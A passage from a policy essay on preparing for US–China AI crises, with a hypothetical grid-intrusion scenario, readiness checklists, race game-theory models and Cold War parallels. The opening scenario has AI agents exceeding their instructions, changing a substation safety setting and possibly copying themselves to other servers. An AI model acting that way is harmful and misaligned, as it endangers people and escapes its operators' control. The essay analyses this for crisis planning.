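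These steps are easy to reverse. The crews can reconnect the substations later, and the engineers copy the programs for investigators before removing them. US forces stay at their normal level of alert. That would change if the programs had also reached nuclear command links, or if Chinese forces were gathering opposite Taiwan, because the break-in might then be the start of something larger.

#### The first day

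At 11 a.m. two substations fail. About 60,000 homes lose power for five hours, and a man who depends on a ventilator dies. Nobody can yet tell whether the agents caused the failure or an exhausted crew made a mistake.

Beijing replies that the company was testing agents that collect electricity prices, that the agents exceeded their instructions, and that the government was not involved. Meanwhile, a recording spreads online in which a Chinese general seems to boast about the attack.

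The national security adviser now runs the response. Under a 2015 law, the energy secretary can order power companies to take emergency measures once the president has declared a grid security emergency in writing, so the president has to consider a declaration early. Only the president should approve anything that Beijing might see as retaliation. The team treats the recording as unproven and says so in public before television stations play it all evening.

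Washington asks Beijing to have the agents shut down at exactly 8 p.m. and says that American forces are making no unusual moves. If the activity stops then, the company can control its agents, and the immediate danger has probably passed. That would not prove the activity was an accident, since an attacker could switch the agents off too. If the activity continues, the agents may have copied themselves to other servers, and American and Chinese engineers would need to work together to find the copies.

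Officials block the company's servers and draft sanctions, but the president does not sign them. Nobody breaks into a Chinese power network for leverage, because Chinese engineers might find the intrusion and take it for the attack Washington says it is trying to avoid. The team would be more inclined to treat the case as deliberate if it found a person directing the agents, or if Beijing refused to preserve the logs.

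#### The first week

By the seventh day, investigators know that one substation failed because an agent changed a safety setting, and the other because a crew member threw the wrong switch. The Chinese company's logs contain no order to cause damage, but 40 minutes of entries are missing. Intelligence analysts put the chance of a deliberate attack at 15%.

The president has to decide how to respond to the missing 40 minutes and to a death that has angered many Americans. If the chance that it was an attack is 15%, retaliation would be more than five times as likely to punish China for an accident as for an attack. The president instead asks for compensation, demands the missing records and imposes 90-day sanctions on the company, which the White House can renew.

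Washington says publicly that a Chinese company's agents caused part of the damage and that it has found no evidence of a government order. It tells Beijing privately that providing full records would end the sanctions early. Beijing can then admit to supervising the company poorly, but not to an attack, which gives it the kind of way out George recommended.

An intercepted order or a credible defector could change the decision. So could finding the same programs dormant in the networks that supply American military bases, because a search for electricity prices would be a poor explanation for their presence there. The president could not undo a strike made in January, but could wait and still respond forcefully in March to anything the investigators proved in February.

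### Judging whether a government is ready

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends more war games, more AI experts whom the government can call on, and more resilient infrastructure. Nearly every government will claim to be working on these. An outsider, such as a journalist or a member of parliament, could check by asking the following questions.

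| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order a company to disconnect an AI system? | A law names the office and its powers | Officials rely on the company's goodwill |
| Can the government examine a model without its maker's help? | Its own experts have done so against the clock | The maker's report is the only evidence |
| When does an incident become a national crisis? | Written thresholds exist | Officials argue about it in every exercise |
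| Do the real decision-makers rehearse? | Ministers and company heads take part, and someone checks that they fix the faults | Deputies attend, and the same faults return |
| Can essential services run without their networks? | Companies have run them by hand for a full day | The backup plan exists only on paper |
| Would the rival answer? | Both sides test the channel and record reply times | Leaders have announced a channel but named no staff |
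| How does the team check evidence? | It needs two independent sources, one of them hard to forge | It would act on one recording or one set of logs |
| How does the team use AI advice? | People record their own view first and keep the questions they asked the model | One system sums up the evidence and recommends the response |
| Can leaders act without committing themselves? | Prepared measures expire unless someone renews them | The list of options starts with strikes |

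Some of the answers will be secret, but an auditor or a parliamentary committee could confirm them without publishing the details. The first two questions matter most because, without legal power over companies and without its own experts, a government in a crisis would depend on whatever a frightened company chose to tell it.

In early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing could have shown an outsider good answers to all nine questions, if only because neither had announced that the incident channel was working. Little is known outside China about whether or how its leaders rehearse for an AI crisis.

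## Testing whether preparation intensifies the competition

A rival that hears about a government's crisis exercise may think the government is trying to avoid a war or getting ready for one. If preparing for a decisive AI moment made leaders more likely to attack or companies more likely to cut corners, governments would do better to prepare less.

### How preparation could do harm

Preparing for a decisive AI moment could spread belief in one. If Washington sets up a team to watch for Chinese superintelligence, officials who never took the idea seriously will start receiving briefings on it, and Beijing will notice. Burdette and Demelash think leaders who hold such beliefs are the most likely to launch a preventive attack. But the team could also weaken that belief by reporting each quarter that nothing decisive has happened.

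Better monitoring can also show that one country is ahead, which could push the other to cut corners or attack. It could instead show both governments that a lead they feared does not exist.

Protective steps can look like mobilisation. A government would disconnect important networks, recall engineers from leave and move its best models to guarded sites whether it expected a cyberattack or was planning one. A rival would find it easier to believe these steps were defensive if they followed a published timetable and the armed forces stayed at their normal level of alert.

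Leaders who trust their safeguards may also take more risks. In a preliminary paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find this effect in a model of two states racing to use a dangerous technology, and call it risk compensation. Suppose a government uses a cautious version of an AI system, with a 1% chance of disaster, because the most powerful version has a 10% chance. If researchers cut the 10% to 4% and the government switches to the powerful version, the risk rises from 1% to 4%. The model also suggests that safety work is more likely to reduce risk between bitter enemies, who have a stronger reason to use the powerful version anyway. The objection is therefore weaker for China and the United States than for two friendlier rivals.

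Finally, describing AI as a race can make policy less flexible. Officials who want money for preparedness will be tempted to promise that the spending will help beat China. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a leader who has said that will find it hard to defend any limit on AI. Officials could instead ask for the same money to protect hospitals from runaway agents. Beijing shares that aim and could copy the effort without losing face.

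### What the race models assume

Many American arguments for racing treat the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs in order to dispute them. In their table, reproduced here with the two countries as the players, only the order of the numbers matters:

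| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | US 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | US 4, China 0 | 2 each |

Now suppose any race carries a risk of disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 2, whoever causes it. If China holds back, Washington gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so restraint can last. If China races, Washington gets minus 2 by holding back and 0 by racing, so it races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are now both stable, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

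RAND's study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* finds a similar shift. As Tan summarises it, safe development by both countries becomes stable when the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first. The players in the study choose before the race begins.

Tan's own model starts with the race under way and reaches a much gloomier result. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that the AI stays under control, D the loss to each country if it does not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

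leader: pV − (1 − p)D − I

follower: −(1 − p)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a government compares leading with following. The government deploys its AI as soon as pV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

With p = 0.5, D = 10 and I = 1, it deploys once winning is worth more than 2, even though deployment has a positive expected value only above 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". Raising D to 100 moves the top of the range to 102 but leaves the bottom at 2, so greater danger does not deter deployment.

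The result depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster. It therefore uses only the column of the table above in which China races. If China would wait too, waiting postpones the disaster and gives both countries time to make it less likely, so D matters again. The model shows what happens once each government is sure that the other won't wait, but it doesn't show that they have to believe this.

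Believing that the rival is careless gives a government more reason to rush. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of staying under control but its rival's has only a 40% chance. With the same numbers, it would deploy even if winning were worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying first. Here the size of the potential disaster does affect the decision, because a bigger one makes the government hurry. Officials who call the other country reckless, perhaps sincerely, may therefore be giving their own government a reason to take more risk.

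Tan expects verification to calm the race at first. As long as inspectors can show that a rival is far from deploying, the leader can be careful. But once they report that the leader is nearly ready, the country that is behind may rush out an unsafe system. Tan argues this in words, and the equations don't include what each side knows, so the final rush is a plausible conjecture, not a result of the model. The suggested remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of it would delay deployment until deploying benefited the two countries combined.

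*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an older model that deals with information directly. Teams in the model differ in skill and choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the chance that its AI is safe equals its level of care.

Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any skill level between 0 and 1, and both think losing is as bad as disaster. If neither knows its own skill or its rival's, each does best to choose a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If everyone knows both skill levels, the leader's care level can't exceed its lead, because otherwise the other team could win by taking no care at all. The average lead is a third, so the average risk rises to 67%. A known lead of 0.8 would lower the risk to 20%, but a known lead of 0.1 would raise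 it to 90%, so sharing information is more dangerous when the race is close.

Stafford and colleagues complicate this conclusion. In their model, if the rivals are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the shared risk falls when it catches up, because it no longer has to gamble to win. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning, catching up raises the risk. Analysts therefore cannot tell from a shrinking gap alone whether the danger is growing.

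### When a pause serves both countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when self-interest would lead two countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each country chooses to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. Racing improves a country's chance of beating a rival that pauses, but a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. C is the harm to each country from that loss of control, relative to the value of a safe win.

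For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these payoffs when both are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence:

| A country's payoff if | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is below about 1.6, racing is better for a country whatever its rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a country should do whatever its rival does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, pausing is better whatever the rival does. If one country is well ahead, it may also pause while its rival keeps racing to overtake it.

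In this model, restraint is easier when the countries are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because cutting corners gives a less certain advantage. An early-warning system that removed this uncertainty could therefore make racing more attractive. Evidence that AI is hard to control would make racing less attractive by raising C.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already see the danger as growing. They cite experts' warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit in Britain and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend in Washington has been less steady than they suggest. The model, which comes from a preprint, treats the race as a single choice and assumes that both countries know how far apart they are. In reality, they choose repeatedly and can respond to each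 other, which makes trust easier to build but also gives each country more chances to break it.

Together, the models suggest that a measure that makes a government more confident its rival will wait can move both countries towards restraint, while one that shows only how close the rival is to success may move them away from it. Of the assumptions involved, diplomats have the best chance of changing the one about what the rival will do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense only against an opponent certain to race.

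### Whether delay or speed is the greater danger

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about which part of the path to AGI is most dangerous. Kreps worries most about the long period of uncertainty before AGI, which she compares to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks faster development could shorten this period, and that AGI might then help by simulating crises, for example by showing leaders how a blockade could lead to war through a chain of reactions they had not considered.

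She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can learn a fair amount about one another's progress, including test results and the size of training runs. She recognises that a country might gain by hiding its progress while others publish theirs, and that leaders might trust a simulation that repeats their own mistakes.

Brundage wrote in 2025 that, barring a major effort to prevent it, AI would be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable computer task by the end of 2027. He saw haste as the danger, and pointed out that outside testers often got only days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes got months. He thinks improved procedures explain only part of the change. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do.

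He also describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and cause serious harm before anyone can intervene. A hotline might be too slow to stop it. The shared simulations Kreps wants could help only if both sides ran them beforehand.

Kreps and Brundage both want outsiders to be able to track large computing centres, and neither recommends a secret sprint. They disagree about whether countries can go fast and be open at the same time. Kreps treats openness as something governments can add to a fast race, whereas Brundage expects the race itself to weaken the habits that openness depends on. They also disagree about how much time is available. If Brundage's forecast is roughly right, the murky period will be short anyway, and going faster will gain little. Kreps's forecast would leave years to agree on tests and inspections, so there would be less need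 to hurry.

The evidence so far favours Brundage on openness. A company close to a breakthrough has the most to gain by hiding it, and a government that thinks the breakthrough is decisive will probably help hide it. Kreps is more convincing on how frightening it is not to know what a rival is doing. Sharing test results and giving notice of large training runs would address her worry without asking anyone to speed up.

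### What Cold War preparations did

The missile gap shows that a mistaken warning can still change policy. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence thought the Soviets might have 500 long-range missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed Soviet lead an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably a handful. The United States was ahead, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

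Better information corrected the mistake, but too late to stop the political momentum. In October 1961, a senior Pentagon official publicly described the strength of America's nuclear forces. This exposed Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles as exaggerated, and some historians think it helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba the next year. For AI, the case suggests that governments should get accurate estimates early and think carefully before announcing that a nervous rival is behind.

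RYAN, a Soviet early-warning programme, is a closer parallel to a system for detecting a decisive moment in AI. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, ordered Soviet spies abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In London they were to watch for lights burning late in government offices and unusual activity at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them.

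RYAN also had a computer model that compared the two countries' overall strength. According to a US government review in 1990, the model set American power at 100, and Soviet leaders felt reasonably safe if their own score was 60 or above. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. A government could easily build a similar index for AI, and a low score could alarm its leaders in the same way.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Relations with the Soviet Union were already very bad: the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. The exercise used some unfamiliar procedures, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe,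 saw the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

Historians still dispute how close this came to war. A US intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not really expected an imminent attack. The 1990 review judged the danger to be much greater, concluding that Washington might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". Simon Miles, who studied records from former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders had experienced no real war scare and that RYAN was still unfinished at the time. The sceptics have the stronger evidence about the leaders' beliefs, but the aircraft alert was real. If Perroots had responded with an alert of his own, Soviet commanders would have had more reason to be afraid.

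RYAN was dangerous more because of its design than because it was a warning programme. Its officers collected signs of an attack and had little reason to report signs that none was coming. News of Soviet fears also had a calming effect in Washington. That November, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended one. In January he gave a noticeably more conciliatory speech.

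The hotline between Washington and Moscow prepared them for crises without visibly intensifying their competition. Neither government treated it as a step towards war, and less than two months after agreeing to it they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Soviet missile forces grew rapidly later in the 1960s, but Moscow's weakness during the Cuban crisis explains that growth much better than the hotline does. The hotline shows that preparing for a crisis need not make rivals more hostile, although one success cannot show that every channel is harmless.

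### What happened in 2026

The record of 2026 is mixed. In the week of the Shenzhen talks in November, Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China while the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. It also still aimed to stay ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as insisting in September that the United States was leading China and would keep leading.

This does not show that preparing for a crisis made the competition worse. The chip controls began in 2022, well before anyone agreed on a channel, and Washington has since loosened and tightened them for reasons that include trade and lobbying. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to do.

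Chinese reactions are more informative because they differ by measure. Beijing supported the incident channel but threatened countermeasures over the chip controls, and state media condemned the American study that discussed bombing data centres. So far, China has objected to measures that weaken or threaten it, not to crisis preparation as such. However, public statements could hide other worries, and we can't observe how China would have acted if Washington had taken none of these measures.

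### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

American preparations can hardly cause Beijing to start racing if it is already racing as fast as it can, but careless preparations could do a lot of damage if it is holding back.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the competition is a race to superintelligence. The secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are largely missing, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that American actors, including technology companies with an interest in the outcome, created and promoted almost all of the race narrative.

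Chinese official texts mostly fit that reading. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 focuses on using AI throughout the economy. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and sets no date for superintelligence. Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, which is hard to reconcile with pursuing lasting dominance.

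Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is his company's goal. Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, one of the signs an analyst would expect before a secret programme.

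The most likely explanation is that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, while the government cares more about applying AI and depending less on foreign technology. This judgement deserves only moderate confidence, because the published plans would look the same if the state had a well-hidden programme. It could also become out of date quickly. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing becomes widespread.

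### Which measures a rival could misread

Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma suggests asking whether a measure makes attacking easier and whether a rival can see what it is for. It also helps to ask whether the government could reverse the measure and what the rival would learn from it. The answers below are judgements, and the details of a measure could change them.

| Measure | Does it favour attack? | Can a rival see its purpose? | Reversible? | What a rival learns |
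|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | No | Yes, because both sides run it | Easily | Some accidents and a few network weaknesses |
| Duty on companies to report incidents | No | Yes, the law is public | Yes, by repeal | How well the government can see its own industry |
| Shared tests of open models | A little, if results reveal attack methods | Yes | No, published results stay known | Who is ahead on those tests |
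| Early-warning team | Not by itself, though it may find targets | Partly | Yes | What the government fears |
| Backup power and spare sites | Slightly, by making retaliation less costly | Mostly, if built openly | Slowly | That an attack would achieve less |
| Secret, hardened laboratories | Possibly, by sheltering an offensive project | No | Slowly | Only that something is hidden |
| Crisis exercises | Depends on the scenario | Only with notice | Yes | Possible responses, if details leak |
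| Inspections of data centres | They could help an attacker choose targets | Yes | Visits can stop, but the knowledge remains | Locations and computing capacity |
| Rules for drones near foreign forces | No | Yes, from how the drones behave | Yes | Little beyond normal operating habits |
| Prepared sabotage, as under MAIM | Yes | No, it looks like preparation for a first strike | Partly | That its networks are unsafe, if it finds the code |
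| Chip export controls | Indirectly, by weakening the rival | No, caution and a bid for dominance look alike | On paper, but the rival may already have replaced the supplier | That the other side wants it to stay behind |
| Public talk of winning a race | Not directly, but it helps justify riskier steps | No | With difficulty | That compromise would cost the leader votes |

Prepared sabotage does worst on Jervis's two questions. An incident channel does well on both, so a government can start with one even if it assumes the worst about its rival's intentions. Chip controls are harder to judge because they may reduce China's ability to build dangerous systems while giving it a stronger reason to try. A government that uses them should at least explain what would lead it to lift them.

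Governments can make several of the other measures safer by carrying them out differently. For example, an early-warning team can record reassuring evidence as carefully as alarming evidence, and inspectors can report a site's total computing capacity without publishing a plan of the building.

Exercises need advance notice. In 1986, European countries, the United States and Canada agreed to announce military exercises of 13,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. That rule would not have covered Able Archer, which mainly tested headquarters and communications. An AI version would have to be based on what participants practise instead of how many soldiers they move. It should cover a drill in which 30 officials rehearse shutting down a foreign data centre.
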